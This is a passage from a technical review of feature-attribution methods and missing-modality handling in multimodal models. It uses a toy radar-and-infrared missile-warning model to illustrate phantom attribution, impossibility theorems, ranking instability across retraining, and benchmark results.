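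A strange input can also push a model towards one verdict. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out parts of a brain scan that did not contain the tumour. The tumour was still visible, but the model changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" and made the same kind of error across many scans. If a stand-in for radar data pushed a warning model towards "no attack" in this way, the analyst would wrongly attribute the change to the loss of radar evidence.

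Sridhar and colleagues compared remedies on eight medical datasets. Changing the stand-in gave inconsistent results. The built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision trees, made the bias worse on two datasets. Retraining on data with random gaps usually helped, but a simple linear correction to the model's outputs often worked as well or better.

That correction would be risky for checking dual confirmation. It adjusts the model's output on incomplete data to match its decision on the complete data, which is sensible when the gaps are irrelevant patches of a scan. But when all the radar data is missing, the correction would push the infrared-only output towards the fused decision and hide the effect the analyst wants to measure.

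### Choosing the least disruptive stand-in

A good stand-in has to remove information without producing a strange input. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested common stand-ins for parts of an image, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled patches. None met both requirements. The ones that removed more information produced stranger images. Using another model to fill the gap with realistic content did not solve the problem.

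With most of these stand-ins, the model also confidently named an object when the stand-in filled the whole image. A warning model is easy to test the same way. Given stand-ins for both sensors, it should return its starting odds (−6 in the toy model). Any other score means that the stand-ins are adding evidence or that the model is reacting to how unusual they are.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose a replacement for each modality. They tested models that process scanned documents using the words, their order, their position on the page and the page image. For each modality they listed several candidate replacements. They then tried every combination, replacing 10, 25, 40 or 80 percent of the input at random and measuring how much worse the model performed. To compare two candidates for the image, they averaged each one's results over all the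 choices for the other modalities.

The best replacement differed by modality. The model LayoutLMv3 lost the least performance when an average image replaced the picture, a "mask" symbol replaced the words, and zeros replaced the position information. The performance gaps between replacements widened as they replaced more of the input. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a replacement that works for infrared will also work for radar.

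Saifullah and colleagues choose the stand-in that does the least damage. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra damage probably comes from the stand-in's strangeness. But a stand-in can also do little damage because it leaves information behind. For alerts, the average radar reading that adds 2 would do well on this test, and a conditioned draw would do better still, because it rebuilds much of the radar evidence from the infrared. Their test also removed at most 80 percent of the input, scattered across modalities, and never removed one modality completely.

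Attribution methods disagreed even when the stand-ins were chosen carefully. For LayoutLMv3 on one large document collection, the image's share of the most important inputs was 18 percent by a gradient-based method, 59 percent by occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time, and 83 percent by a method based on the model's internal attention weights. The gradient-based method and occlusion used the same stand-ins. Saifullah and colleagues rated occlusion the most faithful of 13 methods overall, but their faithfulness tests replaced inputs with the same stand-ins that occlusion used. Picard and colleagues show that the choice of stand-in can determine which method scores best. They prove that even for a simple linear model, zeros favour one group of methods and random noise favours another.

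### Credit for data that never arrived

So far the analyst has removed data that the radar supplied, but in the first minutes after a distant launch there are none to remove, and the system itself has to fill the gap. Suppose infrared adds 8 and the software fills the radar channel with "saw nothing". The score is then −2. Ignoring signs, radar's −4 is a third of the total credit, which is a phantom attribution because the radar supplied no data.

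Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured it in a medical model that predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The model uses six modalities: cognitive tests, demographic details, a magnetic resonance scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, spinal fluid measurements and a genetic test. The 307 participants had complete data, and 91 of them developed dementia. Kamalov hid every subset of the last four modalities, which are costly to obtain, and calculated exact Shapley values for all six. Kamalov could also restore the hidden data and see how the prediction changed.

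He compared five ways of handling the gaps. The Shapley calculation needs a second stand-in, called the reference, for each modality before it receives credit. The table gives the share of credit that went to missing modalities with two references, averaged over all 15 patterns of missing data.

| What fills the gap | Reference: a sample of participants | Reference: the average participant |
|---|---|---|
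| Average values | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Twenty draws conditioned on the available data | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Average values plus a "missing" flag | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| A learned placeholder | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Nothing (the model processes a shorter input) | 13.1% | 19.0% |

The zero is an artefact of using average values both to fill the gap and as the reference. Swapping one for the other changes nothing, so the missing modality gets no credit whatever the model does. An auditor who saw only the zero would wrongly conclude that the system had no phantom attribution.

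With the sample of participants as the reference, phantom attribution was 5 to 10 percent when one modality was missing and 28 to 45 percent when all four were missing. The amyloid scan received the most. The flag gave the lowest average, but the differences from the placeholder and the shorter input were not statistically significant. Kamalov had expected the placeholder and the shorter input to give missing modalities little or no credit.

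Methods with high phantom attribution still predicted well. All five methods ranked patients about equally well, scoring 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.91 on complete data. A developer who checked only these scores would not have noticed the phantom attribution. Some of the credit given to missing tests may reflect the model's use of the fact that a test is missing, which is not necessarily an error. Kamalov could not separate this from credit for invented values.

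### Written reports about missing data

Kamalov then gave the attributions to language models and asked them to write short reports for doctors. Three versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 51,200 reports on 40 of the participants. He checked whether the reports mentioned the missing tests and whether they correctly said that getting a test would change the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points.

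| Instructions to the language model | Missing tests mentioned: Qwen | Claude | Right about a missing test's effect: Qwen | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write freely, with no warning that tests are missing | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Write freely, with the missing tests named | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fill in a fixed template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Fill in the template and correct claims that fail a check | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

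Naming the missing tests also reduced how often Qwen cited them as evidence, from 2.1 to 0.09 percent of its claims. But it did not help either model judge what those tests would have shown, because the attributions did not contain that information. Qwen usually wrote that a missing test would change the assessment, and Claude usually wrote that it would not. Claude's error matches the bias that Javadov and colleagues found in models explaining their own answers.

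The check worked because the software restored the missing data, reran the prediction model and sent wrong claims back for revision. It was much less useful for claims about whether an available test had raised or lowered the risk. In a sample of Qwen's reports, the software picked out 120 claims about the direction or ranking of effects, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. About 12 to 14 percent of Qwen's claims about direction were wrong under each of the four sets of instructions, compared with 0.1 percent or less of Claude's. These figures depend on the judge, and Kamalov could compare it with only 24 reports whose annotations a doctor had confirmed.

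When no data were missing, 3 percent of Qwen's reports still listed a test as unavailable. This never happened with the template, which had a field where the model could write "none".

Phantom attribution also made the reports worse. Kamalov reports that going from no phantom credit to only phantom credit doubled the odds that Qwen would cite a missing test as evidence. A rise of 10 percentage points would therefore increase the odds by only about 7 percent.

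### What carries over to radar and infrared

The percentages don't apply to a warning system. They come from one small model that takes mostly summary measurements as input, and at least two of its six modalities were always present, whereas a warning system without radar has lost one of its only two. The same mechanism still applies, because any value placed in the radar channel can change the score and receive credit.

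A "missing" flag is a simple precaution, but for radar it needs separate settings for "down" and "not yet in view", and neither should apply when a working radar has searched the right area and detected nothing. Engineers would also have to set the flag without regard to whether there was an attack, just as Kamalov hid tests regardless of who later developed dementia. In simulated warning data, "not yet in view" might appear only when there is a missile to come into view, and the model would learn that the flag itself means an attack. To avoid this, the software could calculate when a missile from the reported launch point would become visible to radar, and set the flag the same way for a fire as for a real launch.

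Kamalov could test what a missing modality would change by restoring its true result. At minute five of a warning, nobody knows what the radar will detect, but the software can run the model on each possible result. If infrared adds 8 and the missile is not yet in the radar's view, the toy model scores 2 and issues an alert. A later radar detection worth 8 would raise the score to 10. If the radar searched the right area and detected nothing, the score would fall to −2 and the alert would end.

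## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Better stand-ins or a better formula might fix some of the failures described so far, but two mathematical results show that others would remain. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the credit an input receives may not reveal how the model would respond if that input changed. Caraker and colleagues proved that when two inputs are strongly correlated, retraining a model can reverse their order of importance without making the model less accurate. Radar and infrared are strongly correlated because both respond to the same missiles.

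### Credit and the response to a change

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, also called the efficiency property of Shapley values, means that the credits add up to the model's score for the case minus its average score over a set of reference cases. Linearity, also a Shapley property, means that when a model adds a radar term to an infrared term, radar's credit comes from the radar term alone.

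SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. SHAP calculates Shapley values for a model's individual inputs. Integrated Gradients moves the inputs in small steps from stand-in values to their observed values and adds up each input's effect on the score along the way.

For a model that adds up its evidence, the two properties make radar's credit equal to what the observed track adds to the score minus what radar adds on average over the reference cases, which act as the stand-in. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model would score a slightly different track. Suppose two models each add 8 to the log-odds for a track and 2 on average over the reference cases. As before, the score starts at −6 and the alert threshold is 0.

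| | Steady model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Radar term for the observed track | 8 | 8 |
| Average radar term over the reference cases | 2 | 2 |
| Radar's credit | 6 | 6 |
| Radar term if the echo were 10 percent weaker | 8 | 1 |
| Score from radar alone with the weaker echo | 2 | −5 |

An analyst who has only the credits cannot tell the fragile model from the steady one. Any rule for spotting fragile models from radar's credit that flags the fragile model, say, 70 percent of the time also flags the steady one 70 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

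The general proof builds such pairs for any behaviour near the case in question. It starts with two models that respond differently to small changes, then adjusts their scores for distant reference cases until the credits match. The class of models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way far from it, a condition neural networks easily meet. Some of the reference cases must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the case, because those are the ones whose scores are adjusted.

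Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to practical tasks such as finding inputs a model should not be using and advising people on what to change to get a different decision. The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP fails on every trained model, but their experiments on trained models also gave results close to guessing. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, such as all the numbers in a radar track. The theorem covers the version of SHAP that draws stand-ins without regard to the remaining inputs, and leaves open the version that conditions on them.

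A model can therefore use an input that gets zero credit. If a weak radar track adds 2 to the score, the same as the average reference case, radar's credit is zero, but a stronger track might add 8, and a working radar that detected nothing might subtract 4. Positive credit also does not show that small changes in the input matter. The steady model gives radar a credit of 6, although a somewhat weaker echo would make no difference.

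In a paper whose final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether an alert would still occur if the echo were 10 percent weaker, an analyst can weaken the echo by that amount and run the model again.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any track within the radar's measurement error would have ended the alert. If 5 percent of those tracks would have, 59 runs on randomly chosen tracks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that would have. If only one track in 1,000 would have, a 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 runs.

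### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, asked whether a ranking of inputs by importance can survive retraining. They usually measured an input's importance by averaging the size of its SHAP values over many cases, ignoring signs. They wanted a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the importance of the inputs in the model it describes.
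- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. This has nothing to do with credits adding up to a total.

The proof starts with two acceptable models, one that relies more on radar and one that relies more on infrared. If a ranking of the sensors is complete, it must put one of them first, say radar. If it is also stable, it must put radar first for both models. But to be faithful, it must put infrared first for the second model, so no ranking can have all three properties.

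The result therefore depends on whether models with opposite rankings exist. Statisticians call the existence of many different but similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect. Caraker and colleagues show that it is unavoidable when two correlated inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Swapping the roles of the two inputs in any trained model then gives an equally accurate model with their ranking reversed.

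Radar and infrared are not interchangeable, since their data differ in form and arrive at different times. Two versions of a toy fusion model show that the two sensors can still be ranked in opposite orders. In version 1, a radar detection adds 9 to the score and an infrared detection adds 5. Version 2 swaps these numbers. In both, a working sensor's failure to detect a missile it should have seen subtracts 4.

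| Situation | Version 1 | Version 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detected by both sensors | 8 | 8 | Alert |
| Fire detected by infrared only | −5 | −1 | No alert |
| False track detected by radar only | −1 | −5 | No alert |
| Quiet night | −14 | −14 | No alert |

Both versions get every case right. If fires and false tracks are equally common in the training data, the versions also have the same average error, so training does not favor either one. They differ when a sensor is unavailable and adds nothing to the score. In version 1, radar alone scores 3 and would produce an alert, while infrared alone scores −1 and would not. In version 2, only infrared would produce an alert alone.

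Cases in which the sensors disagree limit how unevenly a model can weight the two sensors. For example, if a radar detection added 12 to the score, the model would issue an alert for every false radar track. But training data may contain few disagreements. If 45 percent of examples are attacks that both sensors detect, 45 percent are quiet nights, 5 percent are fires and 5 percent are false radar tracks, the two sensors' detections still have a correlation of 0.8.

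*Modality Competition* (2022) gives a reason to expect that retraining a network that takes in two modalities could reverse which one it relies on. It analyses a network with a separate encoder for each modality, which converts the raw data into a more compact form. Before training, the weights are random, and by chance one encoder responds slightly better than the other to the patterns that mark a given class. The paper proves that training strengthens this small lead until the network has learned the class from one modality and barely learned the patterns in the other. A new random start could give the lead to the other modality. Warning software might be built and trained quite differently, so its developers would have to retrain it several times to find out whether its reliance on radar and infrared changes.

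### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. The project has 305 checked theorems. The main theorem assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The formulas for particular kinds of model need further assumptions, and checking an early version of these in Lean exposed two contradictions. The checking establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but only experiments can show how often real data meet it.

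The survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each using different random seeds. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of inputs had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68 percent), at least one such pair changed order in more than 10 percent of the models.

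The survey counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one unstable pair of inputs, so datasets with more inputs had more chances to qualify. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 inputs, 35 percent were unstable, compared with 93 percent of the rest. The 68 percent figure therefore does not estimate how likely a particular pair, such as radar and infrared, is to change order. Caraker and colleagues call the figure conservative because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs, but they give two different estimates of the survey's power to detect them, 32 and 60 percent.

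The order of two correlated inputs was unstable only if they were also similarly important. In a set of breast tumour measurements, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48 percent of comparisons between models. Area and the number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82, but their order differed in only 2 percent. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

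It is unclear how different two inputs' effects must be to prevent reversals. Two of the experiments used a correlation of 0.9 but had conflicting results. In one, reversals stopped once the effects differed by 0.2 (1.1 and 0.9). In the other, a difference of 0.2 still produced reversals 48 percent of the time, and they stopped only at a difference of 1.0.

Neural networks, the most likely design for a fusion model, were less stable than trees. On the breast tumour data, 87 percent of all pairs changed order in more than 10 percent of comparisons between networks, compared with 37 percent for trees. Testing every tree model on the same cases, instead of different ones, lowered the 37 percent to 23 percent. Random error in the SHAP calculation explained little of the networks' instability. Repeating the calculation on one fixed network made only 11 percent of pairs unstable.

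*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a similar gap in models that predict how goods are shipped. It compared the five most important of 47 inputs between pairs of training runs. On average, pairs of runs shared more than four of the five for two kinds of tree model, and between two and three for a neural network.

### Averaging over many models

If opposite rankings exist, an analyst has to give up one of the three properties. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They train at least 25 models with different seeds, average each input's importance across them, and report a tie when the difference between two inputs' averages is not statistically significant.

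Averaging makes the rankings more stable. In a synthetic test with a correlation of 0.9, it cut the rate of reversals from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which collects large numbers of nearly optimal decision trees, offers separate evidence. On a banking dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, and using the best 100 trees raised the correlation to 0.64.

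*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion to the impossibility paper, finds that making a single model very large amplifies the instability. When two inputs carry the same information, whichever one the first tree uses accounts for most of the shared signal, so using the other adds less in later trees.

Twenty-five models may also be too few. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, averages over 25 models still disagreed 29.8 percent of the time. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but probably only because there were just 50 models in total and so only one possible average. Caraker and colleagues' formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed to bring the rate for this pair down to 5 percent.

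Averaging has a more serious problem for dual confirmation, because it describes what models trained in a certain way tend to do, whereas a crew needs to know about the model that issued the alert. When both sensors detect an attack, radar contributes 9 in version 1 of the toy model and 5 in version 2, and infrared contributes the reverse. Since the starting score is −6, version 1 would issue an alert from radar alone but not from infrared alone, and version 2 would do the opposite. Averaged over the two versions, however, each sensor contributes 7, which raises the score to 1, so either sensor seems sufficient alone. A crew that saw this tie could easily mistake it for dual confirmation.

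A developer with 25 trained versions could avoid this by counting how many would issue the alert from radar alone, how many from infrared alone, and how many in both cases. For the two toy versions, the counts would be one, one and zero.

### Four runs of one fixed model

A warning centre would presumably use one version of a fusion model at a time. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a single model with fixed weights gives the same ranking every time, and that instability appears only when someone retrains it or compares it with another. With two sensors, an analyst can also run the model on both, on each alone and on neither, and read the exact score in each case. This seems to avoid both impossibility results, because nobody retrains the model and the analyst does not have to infer its behaviour from credits.

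The reply is largely right. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings, so it does not apply to dual confirmation, which depends on the verdict from each sensor alone. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the direct approach of running the model to get those verdicts. Shapley values calculated from the four scores can still give an even split in opposite cases, but the analyst can use the scores themselves. The answers are exact for the chosen stand-ins, though a different stand-in could change them.

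Four runs do not show how close the result was to changing. In the earlier example, radar alone scores 2 in both the steady and the fragile model, so both pass the sufficiency test. Only further runs with slightly altered tracks would show that a 10 percent weaker echo lowers the fragile model's score to −5. Radar measurements always contain some error, so a confirmation that depends on the exact reading is weak.

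Retraining is also still a problem, because it can change the correct answer. Suppose engineers replace version 1 with version 2 during a routine update. The fused score for an attack that both sensors detect is still 8, and accuracy on the test cases is unchanged. The radar track was sufficient alone before the update but is not afterwards, even though the radar evidence is just as strong. The four runs correctly show how each version weighs the radar data, but that weighting is partly a result of chance in training.

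The effect can be large. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender that had to tell each rejected applicant the main reason for the decision. They trained 25 models on data that included five correlated kinds of income. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model the lender used. Each reason could still accurately describe the model that produced it.

Engineers could look for such changes by running each new version on a fixed archive of past and simulated cases, with both sensors and with each alone, and comparing its verdicts with the old version's. For 10,000 cases, this takes 30,000 runs per version. Comparing only the fused verdicts would miss the change from version 1 to version 2.

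## Tests on models whose sensor reliance is known

Developers can check a warning model's assessments against simulations, because whoever writes a simulation knows whether it contains an attack. They cannot check attributions this way. If a method attributes 60 percent of an alert to radar, the simulation does not show whether the correct figure was 60 percent or 10.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which evaluates methods for explaining image classifiers, traces the problem to training. The correct explanation depends on what the model learned, and a model can learn to use unexpected cues. If a researcher outlines the bird in a photograph as the correct explanation, that outline will be wrong for a model that partly relies on the background.

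Researchers therefore build models whose reliance they have fixed in advance and check whether attribution methods recover it, as Bui and colleagues did with synthetic heart data. Adding an obvious cue to the training data does not guarantee that a model will rely on it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a watermark that matches the label of every medical image, which a model could ignore and use the medical features instead. The paper's procedure therefore reassigns the labels so that the original features predict them less well, and then inserts the new cue. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents 130 image classifiers with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as reliance on an object's colour or background. Each classifier has a setting that controls the strength of its reliance.

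### Naming the right modality

*Which Modality Decides?*, published by Hasić, Wang and colleagues in August 2026, reports the most direct test of modality attribution. Each input paired a picture of a coloured handwritten digit with a text record containing a number. The researchers chose the digit and the number independently, so a classifier could identify the digit only from the image and the number only from the text. They trained one classifier to report the digit and another to report the number, with accuracies of 95.4 and 100 percent respectively.

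Hasić and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to 100 inputs for each classifier, repeated the test with three random seeds, and counted how often each method gave the most credit to the right modality.

| Method | Right about the image classifier | Right about the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% |
| EAGLE | 68% | 94% |
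| MultiViz | 57% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution (the new method) | 100% | 100% |

Some of these methods favoured one modality whichever classifier they explained. On average, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for small pieces of the input, gave the image 63 percent of the credit for the image classifier and 52 percent for the text classifier. MM-SHAP gave the text 55 percent for the image classifier and 65 percent for the text classifier. In the table, a method that always named the text would score 0 percent on the image classifier and 100 percent on the text classifier, so MM-SHAP's 97 percent on the text classifier is weak evidence that it can detect reliance on text. An auditor who had tested it only on that classifier would have thought it almost perfect.

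KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP divide each input into many pieces and add up the credit given to each piece, while the two methods with perfect scores treat each modality as a whole. SHAPE does too, but it attributed 88 percent of the image classifier's performance to interaction between image and text, even though the answer was always in the image. That would happen if the classifier lost most of its accuracy whenever a stand-in replaced the text. SHAPE gives one result for a whole test set, so it has no hit rate to compare with the others.

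### Generating inputs that change the verdict

Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) generates its own stand-ins. For a classifier that takes an image and a text, it works as follows:

1. Two generative models, one for images and one for text, propose edited versions of the input. The software favours edits that make the classifier's original answer less likely.
2. The software accepts an edited pair if the classifier's answer changes and the new answer survives several slightly different reconstructions of the image.
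3. It scores four combinations: both originals, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edited versions. The score is the log-odds of the original answer.
4. It calculates each modality's own effect and the interaction with the Shapley–Taylor formula, and averages the results if it has accepted several edited pairs.

An analyst needs only the classifier's output scores, so the method can test a model whose supplier keeps the internal numbers secret. The edits changed the answer for every digit input and for 98.5 percent of inputs in a second test, which paired chest X-rays with written reports. Generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, and Hasić and colleagues recommend the method mainly for offline audits. InterSHAP needs only four runs of the classifier and identified the right modality just as often.

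CMA's stand-ins can make one sensor look sufficient when an alert needs both. The software ranks accepted edits partly by how little they change the input, so edited radar data may still contain some evidence of an attack. In case B of the toy model, the score starts at −6 and each sensor adds 5, so either sensor alone scores −1, which is too low for an alert. If the edits halve both contributions, the edited pair also scores −1, which ends the alert. But the original radar data with the edited infrared data score −6 + 5 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is an alert, and the opposite pairing gives the same result. Both sensors therefore wrongly appear sufficient.

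The edits can also leave one sensor's data unchanged. In case B, removing radar's contribution is enough to end the alert, so the software may change nothing else. The infrared data are then identical in all four combinations and get no credit, although the alert needed them. CMA can still show which changes to the data would have ended an alert, but to test whether radar alone is sufficient, an analyst needs infrared data that add no evidence.

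### Catching a planted shortcut

The digit and number classifiers relied on the same modality every time. Hasić and colleagues also tested whether attribution could reveal occasional reliance on a cue that the classifier should have ignored. They planted three such shortcuts:

- a small mark in the corner of the image that indicated the digit 0, in 2 percent of digit inputs
- a line of text naming a site, which indicated the right digit, in 2 percent of digit inputs
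- a hospital marker burned into the X-ray that indicated "abnormal", in 6 percent of X-ray studies

In one example, the classifier read a 7 with the corner mark as a 0, and removing the mark restored the 7.

The test used inputs on which the classifier followed the shortcut even though the rest of the evidence contradicted it. Hasić and colleagues recorded CMA's image, text and interaction scores for a reference group of inputs, then flagged new inputs whose scores were unlike the group's. The corner mark raised the image's average share of credit from 40 to 75 percent, and the site line raised the text's share from 41 to 73 percent. The hospital marker raised the image's share from 19 to 78 percent.

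At a review threshold of 10 percent, the software flagged every input with an image shortcut but missed 26 percent of those with the text shortcut. Raising the threshold to 20 percent reduced the misses to 19 percent and produced false alarms on 4.4 percent of ordinary digit inputs and 6.7 percent of ordinary X-ray inputs. InterSHAP's scores separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones almost exactly as well as CMA's, but CMA's edits also located the shortcut within the image or text.

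These tests were small, with at most 15 inputs in each digit group and 10 in each X-ray group. No ordinary input triggered a false alarm at the 10 percent threshold, but a method with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would produce none in 15 inputs about a fifth of the time. The threshold is based on ranking against the reference group, so roughly the most unusual tenth of that group will always fall below it. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

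They also acknowledge that a common shortcut can look normal. The software judged each input by its distance from its 25th nearest neighbour in a reference group. Their groups contained only four examples of each shortcut, too few to make one another look normal, but 100 examples could have done so. This would be a serious gap in missile warning. An alert about a distant launch depends entirely on infrared for about the first ten minutes, so any realistic reference group would include infrared-only alerts as normal. The software would therefore not flag an infrared-only alert at minute 20, when radar should have confirmed the attack but had not. A separate reference group for each stage of flight would help, but a model that ignored radar in every case would still look normal.

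Hasić and colleagues then degraded one modality step by step, and the credit shifted to the other, which received 100 percent once the first was completely blank. They point out that this follows from the formula and does not mean that the remaining evidence had become stronger. On a warning display, infrared's share could rise to 100 percent because the radar had failed, even if the infrared evidence had not changed.

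### Inputs that carry the same information

The digit and the number were independent, so only one input contained the information each classifier needed. Radar and infrared data about the same missile overlap, and dual confirmation depends on that overlap. A test with overlapping inputs is harder to design because the data no longer determine which input a model will use.

Wenderoth and colleagues met this difficulty when they validated InterSHAP. When all the information was in one input, or was available only from two inputs together, they could use the rule that generated the answers as the model, so they knew the correct result. But when both inputs contained the same information, several rules would have given the right answers. They trained a neural network on this data and reported its scores, but had no correct result to compare them with.

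The network gave its chosen answer an average probability of 98 percent, compared with about 50 percent when it had no data. InterSHAP attributed 27 percentage points of the increase to the first input, 3 to the second and 19 to their interaction. The network would therefore have given its answer a probability of about 77 percent from the first input alone and 53 percent from the second, which is barely better than guessing. Although the data were redundant, the trained network did not use its two inputs as backups for each other. Part of the gap may come from the stand-ins, since the network was never trained on one input without the other.

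*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested larger models on inputs that overlapped by design. The researchers chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, and presented each as video, sound and text. People could identify the subject from any one of the three at least 93 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced some of the inputs with material about other subjects, in every possible combination, and asked ten models multiple-choice questions about the original subject, with an option to decline to answer.

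The table gives the models' average accuracy on the half of the benchmark that used generated video and sound.

| Inputs still showing the original subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Sound and text | 83.9% |
| Video and sound | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Sound only | 36.4% |

The models relied most on text, although people had found all three inputs about equally easy to identify. Replacing the sound barely reduced accuracy, but the models were right only 36 percent of the time when sound was the only input still showing the original subject. Human annotators judged the remaining input sufficient to answer in at least 96 percent of such cases. A model that also receives contradictory data can therefore fail on an input that would be enough for a person.

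The form of the question changed which input seemed sufficient. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options and let two of the models reply freely, accuracy with only text intact fell to between 0.8 and 4.3 percent, lower than with only video or only sound intact.

The benchmark also shows how scoring can distort Shapley values. Sound received negative credit in seven of the ten models, and Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that it was actively harmful. But the sign of the credit depended largely on how readily a model declined to answer, which almost always counted as correct when all three inputs were wrong. Gemini 2.0 usually declined, and scored 81.8 percent with no intact input and 10.2 percent with only the sound intact. The difference between those two figures accounts for nearly all of sound's Shapley value of −0.24. VideoLLaMA2 seldom declined, scored 16.1 percent with no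 intact input, and had a positive Shapley value for sound.

Confidence hardly reflected the conflict between inputs. Gemini 2.5 averaged 99.7 percent confidence when all its inputs agreed and 98.5 percent when two of the three showed other subjects, although its accuracy fell from 96.5 to 70.5 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step pushed confidence close to 100 percent in six of the eight models for which Al Nazi and colleagues could measure it. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. But the results are still a reason not to treat a high fused confidence score as evidence that the sensors agree.

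### Cameras and lidar

Physical sensors add a further complication because their strengths change from one situation to the next. The largest public study of this is *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026). They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same scenes and recorded which of them found each object. Their database covers about 400,000 objects from the nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo driving datasets.

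The researchers kept the detectors separate because an explanation of a fused model would depend on that model's design. Their results therefore show where each sensor alone was enough to detect an object, not what a fused model relied on. The former is closer to what dual phenomenology requires. The breakdown by distance comes from 187,544 objects in nuScenes.

| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
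|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |

The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8 percent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 percent of trucks, which are large enough to reflect many laser pulses. Lidar found a larger share of objects than the camera did, by an average of 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 behind it. Its lead was larger behind the car probably because the rear camera has a wider lens.

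The two detectors also missed the same objects more often than chance would predict. The camera detector missed 53.6 percent of all objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 percent. Both missed the same object in 31 percent of cases, compared with the 21 percent expected if their misses were unrelated. The excess appears in every distance band, so distance alone does not explain it. Although the sensors use different physical effects, their failures were not independent, because some objects are hard for both to detect.

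Cao and colleagues then trained a model to predict, from an object's distance, type, size and other attributes, which detectors would find it. Their Shapley values therefore credited these attributes and not the sensors. They calculated the values separately for each distance zone. The number of laser reflections mattered most within 10 metres, the type of object between 10 and 30, its size between 30 and 50, and its distance beyond that. The usual calculation, pooled over all objects, ranked laser reflections first, distance second and type third, which hid these changes. The separate calculations did better than a pooled method in a faithfulness test, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the separate calculations because it replaced attributes with averages from the same zone.

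They also used their results to improve real fused models. They made a map from the training data showing how reliable each sensor was at each place around the car, and added it to four existing detectors. BEVFusion's average precision rose from 68.5 to 69.6. Retraining without the map raised it by only 0.3 points, and a random map lowered it by 0.2. The gain was not statistically significant for GAFusion, whose design already adapts its use of the sensors. Some fused models had evidently not learned by themselves how much weight to give each sensor in each place.

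Cao and colleagues' figures have two limits that matter for warning. They cover only whether the detectors found real objects, so they don't show how often both sensors report something that isn't there. They also depend on the detectors used. The share of pedestrians found only by the camera was 6.4 percent with the weakest camera detector and 13.7 percent with the strongest, though it was higher than the share for cars with every camera detector.

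### Fused models that favour one sensor

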